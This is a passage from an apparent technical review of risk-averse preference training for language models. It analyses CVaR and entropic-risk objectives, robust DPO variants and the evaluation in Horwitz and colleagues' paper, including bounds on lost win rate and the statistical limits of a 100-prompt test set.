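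The gains are larger on prompts with more disagreement. On the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, the second version won 11 comparisons with the baseline, tied 80 and lost 9. On the fifth with the most, it won 51, tied 45 and lost 4. Some of the fall in spread on those high-disagreement prompts is probably regression to the mean, because the paper grouped prompts by disagreement about the baseline's own answers. Two of the paper's combined scores (the mean minus twice the spread) for the high-disagreement prompts are also 0.30 higher than its other columns imply. With the correct values, 6.70 and 7.04, both versions still beat every competing method that the researchers applied to the same untuned model. The best of those methods scored 6.33.

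Since few developers can collect several ratings for every candidate, Zou and colleagues also tried using the spread of a reward model's scores when they reworded the response. The rank correlation between this spread and human disagreement was 0.65, or 0.41 after they controlled for mean reward and length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MT-Bench, the second version of the rule lowered the spread from 6.50 to 5.29, while reward fell only slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46. The rule therefore finds responses on which the reward model is stable, but only the human ratings measure whether people agree about them.

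None of these ratings involves an opposing response. Satisfaction with a single answer is arguably closer to a user's experience than a win probability is, but the results can't show whether a policy trained on risk over opponents would satisfy more people.

### Tokens and later changes to the policy

A language model writes a response one token at a time, and its random choice of each token is another source of variation. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at every step. To value a partial response, it applies the risk measure to the values of the possible next steps, which are calculated in the same way.

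Nesting is much more cautious than applying the measure once. Suppose a response depends on two fair coin tosses and gets reward 0 if both come up tails and 1 otherwise. CVaR at α = 0.5, applied once to the final reward, is 0.5. With nesting, the value after a first tail is 0, because the worse half of the next toss gives reward 0. The value before any toss is also 0, because the worse half of the first toss is a tail, which has value 0. Over hundreds of tokens, nesting even a mild measure can bring the value close to the worst case.

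Their method, Ra-DPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

−log σ( β[a(y_w) − a(y_l)] − β[D(y_l) − D(y_w)] ).

Here y_w is the winner, y_l is the loser, and D is the sum, over the positions in a response, of a risk measure Φ applied to log[π_ref(z)/π(z)], where the next token z is drawn from the reference policy. If Φ is the mean, D is a sum of KL divergences, so the risk measure applies to the model's drift from the reference. Zhang and colleagues report a better balance between drift and alignment on IMDb film reviews, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and AlpacaEval.

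Anyone implementing Ra-DPO should check which tail the code's risk measure emphasizes. Zhang and colleagues require Φ to be concave and translation-invariant, which suits a quantity to be maximized, but drift is to be minimized. Entropic risk with positive τ meets both requirements. At τ = 1 it averages exp(−log[π_ref/π]) = π/π_ref over tokens from the reference policy. That average is always 1, so D is zero and Ra-DPO becomes ordinary DPO. For larger τ, D is negative whenever the policies differ. CVaR can also be negative when it averages the lower tail. If the reference gives two tokens equal probability and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the mean log-ratio is 0.51, the average of the lower half is −0.59 and that of the upper half is 1.61. Only the upper half gives more weight to the tokens that the trained model has suppressed.

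Ra-DPO assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and has no opponent distribution. It may help a model keep abilities it had before training, but a model that stays close to its reference at every token can still lose badly to particular rivals.

Entropic risk can also guard against later changes to the model. According to Horwitz and colleagues, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2026) make the model less brittle under further fine-tuning by adding to GRPO an entropic objective defined over policies within a limited KL divergence of the current one. This could work because, in the dual form, the adversary now shifts probability among the policy's own responses instead of among opponents. If a policy earns 0.95 on half its responses and 0.35 on the rest, the adversary at τ = 1 lowers its expected reward from 0.65 to 0.56, but it could not lower the expected reward of a policy that always earned 0.65.

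This is the exploration objective of Jiang and colleagues with the sign of τ reversed, and it too concerns the policy's own rewards. It favours policies whose responses are all about equally good. If the reward were the expected win rate, G, with its expected win rate of 0.65, would count as perfectly safe under this objective. The adversary can also only reweight responses that the policy already gives, while real fine-tuning can introduce new ones.

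### Uncertain and corrupted preferences

Some methods guard against uncertainty about what people prefer, which should shrink as data accumulate.

In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) start from the probability that a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) beats the average one, which is close to an expected win rate. They represent what is known about this probability with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters roughly count the comparisons the trajectory has won and lost. A trajectory's reward is the log-odds of beating the average. They then fit a model of the whole reward distribution and train a policy on its CVaR.

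Xu and colleagues' method penalises scarce evidence. If the parameters are simply the vote counts, a trajectory that won 8 of 10 comparisons has a CVaR of 0.63 at α = 0.25, while one that won 80 of 100 has a CVaR of 0.75. With enough comparisons, the method would rate a response that beats every opponent 65% of the time and one with G's record as equally good. Xu and colleagues report that it outperformed other methods in maze navigation and robot control, especially in the worst cases, and they also applied it to a language model.

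Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, use a simpler penalty. They assume that the true reward of y is within κ(y) of its estimate r̂(y) and optimise for the worst case, which gives

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp( (r̂(y) − κ(y))/β ).

The resulting policy is the ordinary DPO policy with each response's weight multiplied by exp(−κ(y)/β), so a developer can apply this factor to a trained model. The penalty κ(y) is larger for responses that are less well connected to the others by comparisons. If A and B have been compared 100 times and B and C only 4 times, C's penalty is about twice that of A or B. With only two responses, the penalties are equal and cancel, however few comparisons there are.

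In a small gridworld with uneven data, the robust policy scored 0.609 against 0.570 for DPO, with 73% fewer constraint violations. The language-model evidence is much weaker. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy at identifying the preferred response stayed at 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.67, which includes chance. The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses rose from 21.97 to 23.05. Ahmed and colleagues say the reweighting in that test gives less weight to responses on ambiguous prompts. An equal penalty on every response to a prompt would cancel when the probabilities were normalised, so it could not change the policy.

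A training method can also correct for wrong labels directly. Zou and colleagues tested two versions of DPO that do this, cDPO and rDPO, and found that cautious selection still helped after training with either one. With rDPO, cautious selection barely changed the mean rating (8.17 to 8.15) but raised the average over the worst 10% of prompts from 7.20 to 7.60. Robust training and caution over judges therefore seem to address different problems.

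Caution about outcomes can make wrong labels more harmful. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that maximises the CVaR of its total reward while an adversary flips up to C of its K comparison labels. Up to smaller terms and logarithms, they bound the total shortfall from the best policy by

(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of reward features and κ here measures how strongly verdicts respond to differences in reward. Lowering α from 1 to 0.125 multiplies the first term, which comes from ordinary sampling, by 2.8, and the second, which comes from the flipped labels, by 8. Their algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons about which the reward estimate is most uncertain, and it fixes each weight before it sees the label. In simulations with four kinds of attack, it consistently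 had less regret than the same method without weights.

The bound assumes linear rewards and a fixed reference trajectory, so it doesn't apply to preference games. The factor of 1/α still applies, because it comes from the dual form of CVaR, in which the adversary can multiply an opponent's share by up to 1/α. Suppose a judge model overrates a response by 0.2 against opponents that make up 5% of μ. The expected win rate is then 0.01 too high, but if those opponents are in the tail, CVaR at α = 0.125 is 0.08 too high. At β = 0.1, the error multiplies the response's weight by 1.1 under the mean and by 2.2 under CVaR.

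## Does robustness cost expected win rate?

A risk-averse objective sometimes favours a response with a lower expected win rate because its results are steadier, so we would expect the trained policy to win less often on average. But in experiments by Horwitz and colleagues, risk-averse training improved results on the hardest prompts and, by their account, did not reduce average performance. They call this "robustness without a performance tax". Against fixed opponents, this can be true only to a limited extent.

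### The cost against fixed opponents

Let J(π) be a policy's expected win rate minus its KL penalty. The risk-neutral policy π\* maximises it, and J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The risk-averse policy π_R therefore falls short of the maximum by

J(π\*) − J(π_R) = β KL(π_R ‖ π\*).

As long as training finds the optimum and the opponents stay the same, training with a risk measure cannot produce a policy with a higher expected win rate than π\*.

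To bound the shortfall, let g(y) = w(y) − R_y, the amount by which risk adjustment lowers the score of y. The risk-averse policy maximises J(π) − Σ π(y)g(y), so it does at least as well as π\* on that objective. Rearranging gives

J(π\*) − J(π_R) ≤ Σ [π\*(y) − π_R(y)] g(y) ≤ max g − min g.

The cost thus depends on how much g differs between responses. If risk adjustment lowers every score equally, there is no cost.

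The spread D is max g − min g. For entropic risk, g lies between 0 and τ/8, so D is at most τ/8. For CVaR, the mean equals α times the CVaR plus (1 − α) times the average of the remaining outcomes. That average is at most 1, so D is at most 1 − α.

A second bound is often tighter. Since π_R is proportional to π\*(y) exp(−g(y)/β), the exact shortfall equals

β log E[exp(g(Y)/β)] − E[g(Y)], with Y drawn from π_R,

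and Hoeffding's lemma makes this at most D²/(8β). At τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the first bound limits the cost to 12.5 percentage points and the second to 2.0.

Neither bound is much use when risk aversion is strong. At τ = 10, the first is 1.25, but a win rate can't fall by more than 1. For CVaR at α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, the two bounds are 0.75 and 0.70. Horwitz and colleagues feature these settings most, and the bounds would allow almost any drop in win rate there. Their description of the training set-up doesn't give β.

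In the example with S and G, CVaR at α = 0.5 leaves S's score unchanged and lowers G's by 0.30. The bounds are then 0.30 and 0.11, and the actual shortfall is 0.067. Lost win rate accounts for 0.027 of the shortfall, and a larger KL penalty accounts for the rest.

The loss in expected win rate can come close to the first bound when β is small. CVaR at α = 0.5 ranks G, which averages 35% over the worst half of its match-ups, below a response that wins 36% of the time against every opponent. A policy that followed this ranking with little KL penalty would lose 29 percentage points of expected win rate.

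### Why raw win rates can mislead

Experimenters usually report win rates without the KL penalty and compare models trained with the same β. With S and G at β = 0.1, the CVaR policy wins 60.4% of the time, 2.7 points less than the policy trained on the mean, but its KL divergence is 0.425, compared with 0.030 for the mean-trained policy. A risk-neutral policy with the same KL divergence as the CVaR policy, which requires β = 0.02, would win 64.6% of the time, so the gap at equal KL divergence is 4.2 points rather than 2.7.

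The same problem can make risk aversion look better than it is. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example with opponents' scores of 0 and 2, the policy trained with CVaR at β = 0.1 gives the better response 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the neutral policy, and its expected win rate is 67.3% compared with 66.6%. Neutral training with β = 0.082 would produce the same policy, so the improvement is not due to risk aversion.

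A change of opponents can also hide or reverse the loss in expected win rate. S, the risk-averse policy, wins more often than G once the harder type makes up more than 58% of opponents. A risk-averse model could therefore do better on average against new opponents without contradicting the bounds.

In self-play, every policy wins exactly half its contests with itself, so the cost has to show up against someone else. The neutral equilibrium π\* is its own best reply, which implies that for any other policy π,

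P(π beats π\*) ≤ 1/2 + β [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π\* ‖ π_ref)].

At β = 0.1, a risk-averse policy that beat the neutral policy 55% of the time would need a KL divergence at least 0.5 higher than the neutral policy's. However, the inequality doesn't require any loss of expected win rate, and robustness caused none in the four-response game with A, B, C and D.

### How Horwitz and colleagues tested their method

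Horwitz and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses with labels for which is more helpful and how harmful each one is. They started from a version of Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general instructions. All their own policies used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training lasted ten passes through the data, or 4,680 steps, on a single graphics card.

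The judge during training was PairJudge, a classifier trained on a mixture of general preference data and the PKU safety labels. PairJudge also chose the preferred response in the final evaluation. The PKU Beaver cost model, which was not used in training, scored harmfulness.

Each policy then faced eight opponents. Five were the SFT model at different temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. The other three were outside chat models: SmolLM2 and two sizes of Qwen. The policies gave four responses to each prompt. The held-out prompts came in four groups: random prompts, prompts whose preference and safety labels conflict, prompts that drew the most severe unsafe responses, and prompts that drew the mildest unsafe responses. Each group had 100 prompts, although the appendix counts 136 in the mildest group.

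A policy got a "combined" win only if its response was both preferred and safer. Two equally good policies can therefore each win well under half the time. If preference and safety were unrelated, each would win 25%.

The table shows each model's combined win rate, in percent, on its worst 12.5% of prompts. The last two columns are averages over the four groups. The first gives the change in the score on the worst 25% of prompts compared with neutral IPO, and the second gives the robustness ratio, which is the score on the worst 25% as a percentage of the model's mean.

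| Model | Random | Conflict | Most severe | Mildest | Change, worst quarter | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 2.5 ± 1.6 | 2.4 ± 1.8 | 1.9 ± 1.8 | 2.4 ± 1.7 | | 18.3 |
| EGPO, downloaded | 4.8 ± 2.5 | 4.8 ± 2.9 | 11.0 ± 3.5 | 9.1 ± 3.6 | | 28.5 |
| Neutral IPO | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 | 0 | 65.6 |
| Neutral Nash-MD | 22.9 ± 7.8 | 28.0 ± 7.1 | 52.5 ± 5.3 | 39.2 ± 6.0 | | 59.5 |
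| Neutral extragradient | 27.9 ± 8.3 | 32.4 ± 7.9 | 54.9 ± 5.2 | 41.2 ± 6.3 | | 62.5 |
| IPO, entropic τ = 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 | +0.7 | 66.2 |
| IPO, entropic τ = 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 | +5.0 | 69.7 |
| Extragradient, entropic τ = 5 | 36.8 ± 10.9 | 34.1 ± 7.0 | 57.2 ± 5.5 | 44.5 ± 6.7 | +0.2 | 66.1 |
| IPO, CVaR α = 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 | +2.0 | 67.6 |
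| IPO, CVaR α = 0.125 | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 | +0.3 | 66.1 |

"IPO" here means online IPO, the version that uses online mirror descent in self-play. EGPO is an earlier extragradient method, and the researchers downloaded its published model. The neutral extragradient row is the version they retrained themselves.

Entropic risk at τ = 10 gave the best result in every group. On random prompts it raised the worst-12.5% score from 27.1 to 37.1, a relative gain of 37%. None of the other four risk-averse models beat neutral IPO on this measure in either of the two unsafe groups.

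Horwitz and colleagues say that the gains hold in all four groups at once, but this is true only of τ = 10. In the worst-quarter scores, 7 of the 20 changes are losses, the largest being 4.7 points for the extragradient model on the mildest prompts. Averaged over the five models, the change is +4.7 points on random prompts, +2.2 on conflict prompts, +0.6 on the most severe and −1.0 on the mildest. They describe the conflict group as having the largest gains, but in their figures the random group gains the most.

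The change in the extragradient row's worst-quarter score reflects both the optimiser and the risk measure. Compared with neutral extragradient training, which is a fairer baseline, entropic risk at τ = 5 improved the worst-12.5% score in every group, by 8.9, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3 points.

### Did the average fall?

The tables don't give mean win rates, but they do limit them. If a model's worst-quarter score is Δ points above neutral IPO's score C, and the two robustness ratios are r and r₀ (as fractions), the difference in means is

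(C + Δ)/r − C/r₀.

C is missing, but two conditions limit its value. Each model's worst quarter must score at least as high as its worst eighth, and its best three quarters can't average more than 100%. On random prompts, these conditions put C between about 30 and 48.

For τ = 10, the mean combined win rate must then have risen by about 2 to 5 points on random and conflict prompts, and by about 1.5 to 2 points in the other two groups. None of the other IPO models lost more than about a point in any group. Compared with the neutral IPO run in the table, risk aversion reduced combined wins little or not at all, and the best setting increased them.

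The models were trained on PairJudge's preference probability, not on combined wins, so the theory applies to the preference win rate. Horwitz and colleagues report neither a loss nor a gain in that rate. In all four groups, the risk-averse and neutral models trained with eight sampled opponents had nearly the same distribution of preference win rates over prompts. The improvements they claim over neutral training are in safety and combined wins, and they put the safety gain on random prompts at 1 to 3 points.

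They also say that the drop in preference win rate is not statistically significant, but a test with 100 prompts could easily miss a modest drop. If win rates vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points, the mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of 2.5 points. The 2.7-point drop in the example with S and G would then be hard to distinguish from zero, although comparing two models on the same prompts would make this easier.

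### Are the neutral runs a fair control?

The neutral runs in the table sampled one opponent for each score, and the risk-averse runs sampled eight. The risk-averse runs needed more because a risk measure has no effect with a single opponent, but extra opponents also make the training target less noisy. For G, the estimated expected win rate has a standard deviation of 0.30 with one opponent and 0.11 when averaged over eight. The models in the table therefore differ in both their risk objective and the noise in their training target.

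Horwitz and colleagues trained neutral models with eight opponents, but they show the results only in figures. In the appendix, they describe the risk-averse and neutral eight-opponent models as "largely indistinguishable" on random prompts, where the table shows the largest gains. Most of the rise from 27.1 to 37.1 is therefore probably due to sampling more opponents, not to risk aversion.

The evidence for risk aversion is better on the harder groups. According to the appendix, the risk-averse models begin to outperform the neutral eight-opponent models on conflict prompts, most clearly on the most severe ones. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where CVaR at α = 0.25 scores 56.5 on the severe prompts and neutral IPO with one opponent scores 57.2. If both results are right, sampling more opponents made neutral training worse on those prompts, which would be strange, and noise is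 a simpler explanation.

The main text and appendix also contradict each other on average performance. According to the main text, the risk-averse models match or beat the neutral eight-opponent model on random prompts against every opponent, in preference, safety and combined wins. According to the appendix, the neutral eight-opponent models and a group-weighted model have the highest mean safety and combined wins on the same prompts. If the appendix is right, risk aversion did lower average performance.

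The risk-averse runs also differed in using a sampler that put at least four examples from each severity group in every batch. In a batch of 64, this mainly affects groups that make up less than about 6% of the data. The rarest group may well be the most harmful one, so the sampler could have improved safety even if the risk measure had no effect.

Horwitz and colleagues also trained two models that apply risk to severity groups instead of opponents. The first, called gDRO, weights safe, mild, medium and severe examples in the fixed ratio 1:2:4:8. It has no adversary, so it isn't group DRO in the usual sense. The second applies CVaR at α = 0.25 across the groups. According to the main text, both were a few points behind the opponent-risk models on random prompts. They did better than neutral training on the unsafe prompts but were less consistent across groups. The appendix's statement about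 the highest means also covers gDRO, so the ranking on random prompts is uncertain here too.

### Why more risk aversion didn't always help more

Doubling τ from 5 to 10 raised the average worst-quarter gain from 0.7 to 5.0 points, while halving α from 0.25 to 0.125 cut that gain from 2.0 to 0.3 points. A steady effect of risk aversion wouldn't produce this pattern.

The most extreme CVaR setting may have done worse because its score depends on so few opponents. At α = 0.125, only one of the eight sampled opponents counts, so one unusual opponent or one error by the judge can determine the score. Entropic risk uses all eight win probabilities, even at τ = 10, so this can't explain why τ = 5 achieved so little.

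The effect of risk aversion can also vary with the game. *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* (2023) trained agents at nine levels of risk aversion to play two simulated games, then had every pair play 200 times. In sumo wrestling, agents did better with each increase in risk aversion. In volleyball, no agent won consistently, some beat each other in a cycle, and one beat a more cautious agent 97% of the time. These games have little in common with judging text, but they show that a jagged relationship between risk aversion and win rate can be real.

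### What 100 prompts can show

Chance may be enough to explain the differences between settings. With 100 prompts, the worst 12.5% consists of only 12 or 13. The standard error of a CVaR estimate from n prompts is approximately

SD[max(b − X, 0)] / (α√n),

where X is the win rate on a prompt and b is the α-quantile. Suppose the win rates on the worst eighth of prompts are spread evenly between 10% and 45%, giving a score close to neutral IPO's 27.1. The standard error is then 5.4 points, and a 95% interval extends almost 11 points either way.

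The printed margins of 12.3 and 9.5 points are about that size, so they may be 95% intervals. In the main text, Horwitz and colleagues say that they report standard deviations across runs, but in the appendix they describe 95% intervals from resampling the results. They don't say how many times they trained each model. Resampling prompts would miss the variation between training runs, which could be large.

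If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the 10-point gain on random prompts has a margin of 15.5 points. Since both models answered the same prompts, a paired comparison would probably narrow it. Without pairing, reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 970 prompts.

Sampling more outputs per prompt wouldn't replace those prompts. More generally, *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that estimating a tail average accurately can take many complete runs, because few runs reach the worst outcomes.

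That work also describes a case in which the tail score adds no information to the mean. If a model wins every comparison on more than three quarters of the prompts, all its losses fall in the worst quarter, so a two-point rise in the mean raises the worst-quarter score by eight points. This nearly happens against the SFT model at its two highest temperatures, where its responses are so poor that every policy wins almost all the time. A gain that is larger further into the tail may therefore be the same improvement averaged over fewer prompts.

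The results by type of harm rest on even less data. Horwitz and colleagues report robustness ratios of at least 0.64 in most of 17 harm categories on the most severe prompts, compared with 0.10 to 0.32 for the SFT model. If each of the 100 prompts belongs to only one category, a category has about six prompts on average, so its worst quarter is one or two prompts.

The robustness ratio rises when the tail improves, but also when the mean falls faster than the tail. A model with a mean of 70% and a worst-quarter score of 50% has a ratio of 71. One with a mean of 64% and a worst-quarter score of 48% has a ratio of 75, although it is worse on both measures.

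### How could risk over opponents help on the hardest prompts?

The risk measure in these runs applies to the opponents for each prompt separately and gives no extra weight to difficult prompts, whereas the evaluation identifies the prompts on which a policy does worst. Horwitz and colleagues call the two kinds of risk complementary but distinct, and argue that consistent gains across the four groups mean the method accounts for the variety of hard cases. They also say the theory predicts larger benefits when the distribution changes. None of this explains how risk aversion over opponents improves performance on hard prompts.

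It could happen if the opponents' strengths differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the choice is still between S and G, and training uses an even mix of the two opponent types on every prompt. In the evaluation, the harder type makes up 80% of opponents on half the prompts and 20% on the other half.

| Policy | Prompts with mostly hard opponents | Prompts with mostly easy opponents | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
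| Trained on the mean | 51.9% | 74.3% | 63.1% |
| Trained on CVaR, α = 0.5 | 59.0% | 61.7% | 60.4% |

Risk aversion over opponents raises the win rate on the worst half of prompts by 7 points here but lowers the mean win rate by 2.7 points. This mechanism should therefore reduce expected win rate unless the evaluation opponents are harder overall than those in training.

Steadier responses could also help. Horwitz and colleagues report that, across repeated responses to the same prompt, the risk-averse models' win rates had about a third to a fifth of the variance of the SFT and EGPO models' win rates, and less variance than those of the neutral eight-opponent models. Part of the gap with the SFT and EGPO models follows from those models' lower win rates, since a policy that nearly always wins has little room to vary.

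Lower variance between responses can raise the measured score on the worst prompts even when no prompt becomes easier. Suppose two policies each win 70% of the time on every prompt. Every response from the first has a 70% chance of winning, while responses from the second are equally likely to have a 90% or a 50% chance. With four responses per prompt, as in this evaluation, most of the second policy's responses to some prompts will be weak ones. Its expected score on the worst 12.5% of prompts is about 55%, compared with 70% for the first, although neither policy has any hard prompts. Consistency is useful to someone who will read only one response, but it doesn't mean the policy handles difficult requests better.

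Finally, the risk-averse models may simply have moved further from the starting model. The mirror-descent versions had a slightly higher KL divergence than their neutral counterparts, and a policy that moves further tends to concentrate on fewer responses. Five of the eight evaluation opponents were versions of the starting model, so moving further in the same direction could raise win rates on every kind of prompt. Horwitz and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' objectives rather than to how well the models optimise them, but none of their comparisons matches the models on KL divergence.

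### Evidence from elsewhere

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated these experiments or published a critique, although the code is public. Ni and Lai cite the paper, but their simulations test a different algorithm.

Work on image generators suggests that the cost depends on the method as well as the task. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses CVaR to steer diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, towards high-reward images. With one sampling method and a reward for images that compress well, CVaR raised both the mean reward and the average of the lower tail. With another sampler, on pictures of cats, it raised the tail average but lowered the mean. CVaR can raise the mean because the ordinary sampler doesn't fully maximize it, so a risk-averse change can incidentally correct some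 of the sampler's errors. Risk-neutral preference training of a language model may leave similar room for improvement.

In their review of earlier work, Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge that risk-sensitive learning can lower expected performance. They tested only safety training with LoRA on one dataset, and they expect the size of the effects and the best risk settings to depend on the task.

Whether robustness justifies a lower expected win rate depends on how well the alternative would have done. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that worst-case value isn't always the right benchmark when the learned reward may be wrong. It proposes regret instead, which is the difference in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy for whichever reward turns out to be true.

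The same idea applies to opponents. If we ignore the KL penalty, a policy that maximises its win rate against the harder opponent type always gives S. If all the opponents are the easier type, this policy wins 60% of the time when G would have won 95%, a regret of 35 points. Always giving G has a regret of 25 points if they are all the harder type. Giving G 58% of the time keeps the regret below 15 points in both cases. Ordinary training on the mean produces a similar policy at β = 0.1, giving G 62% of the time.
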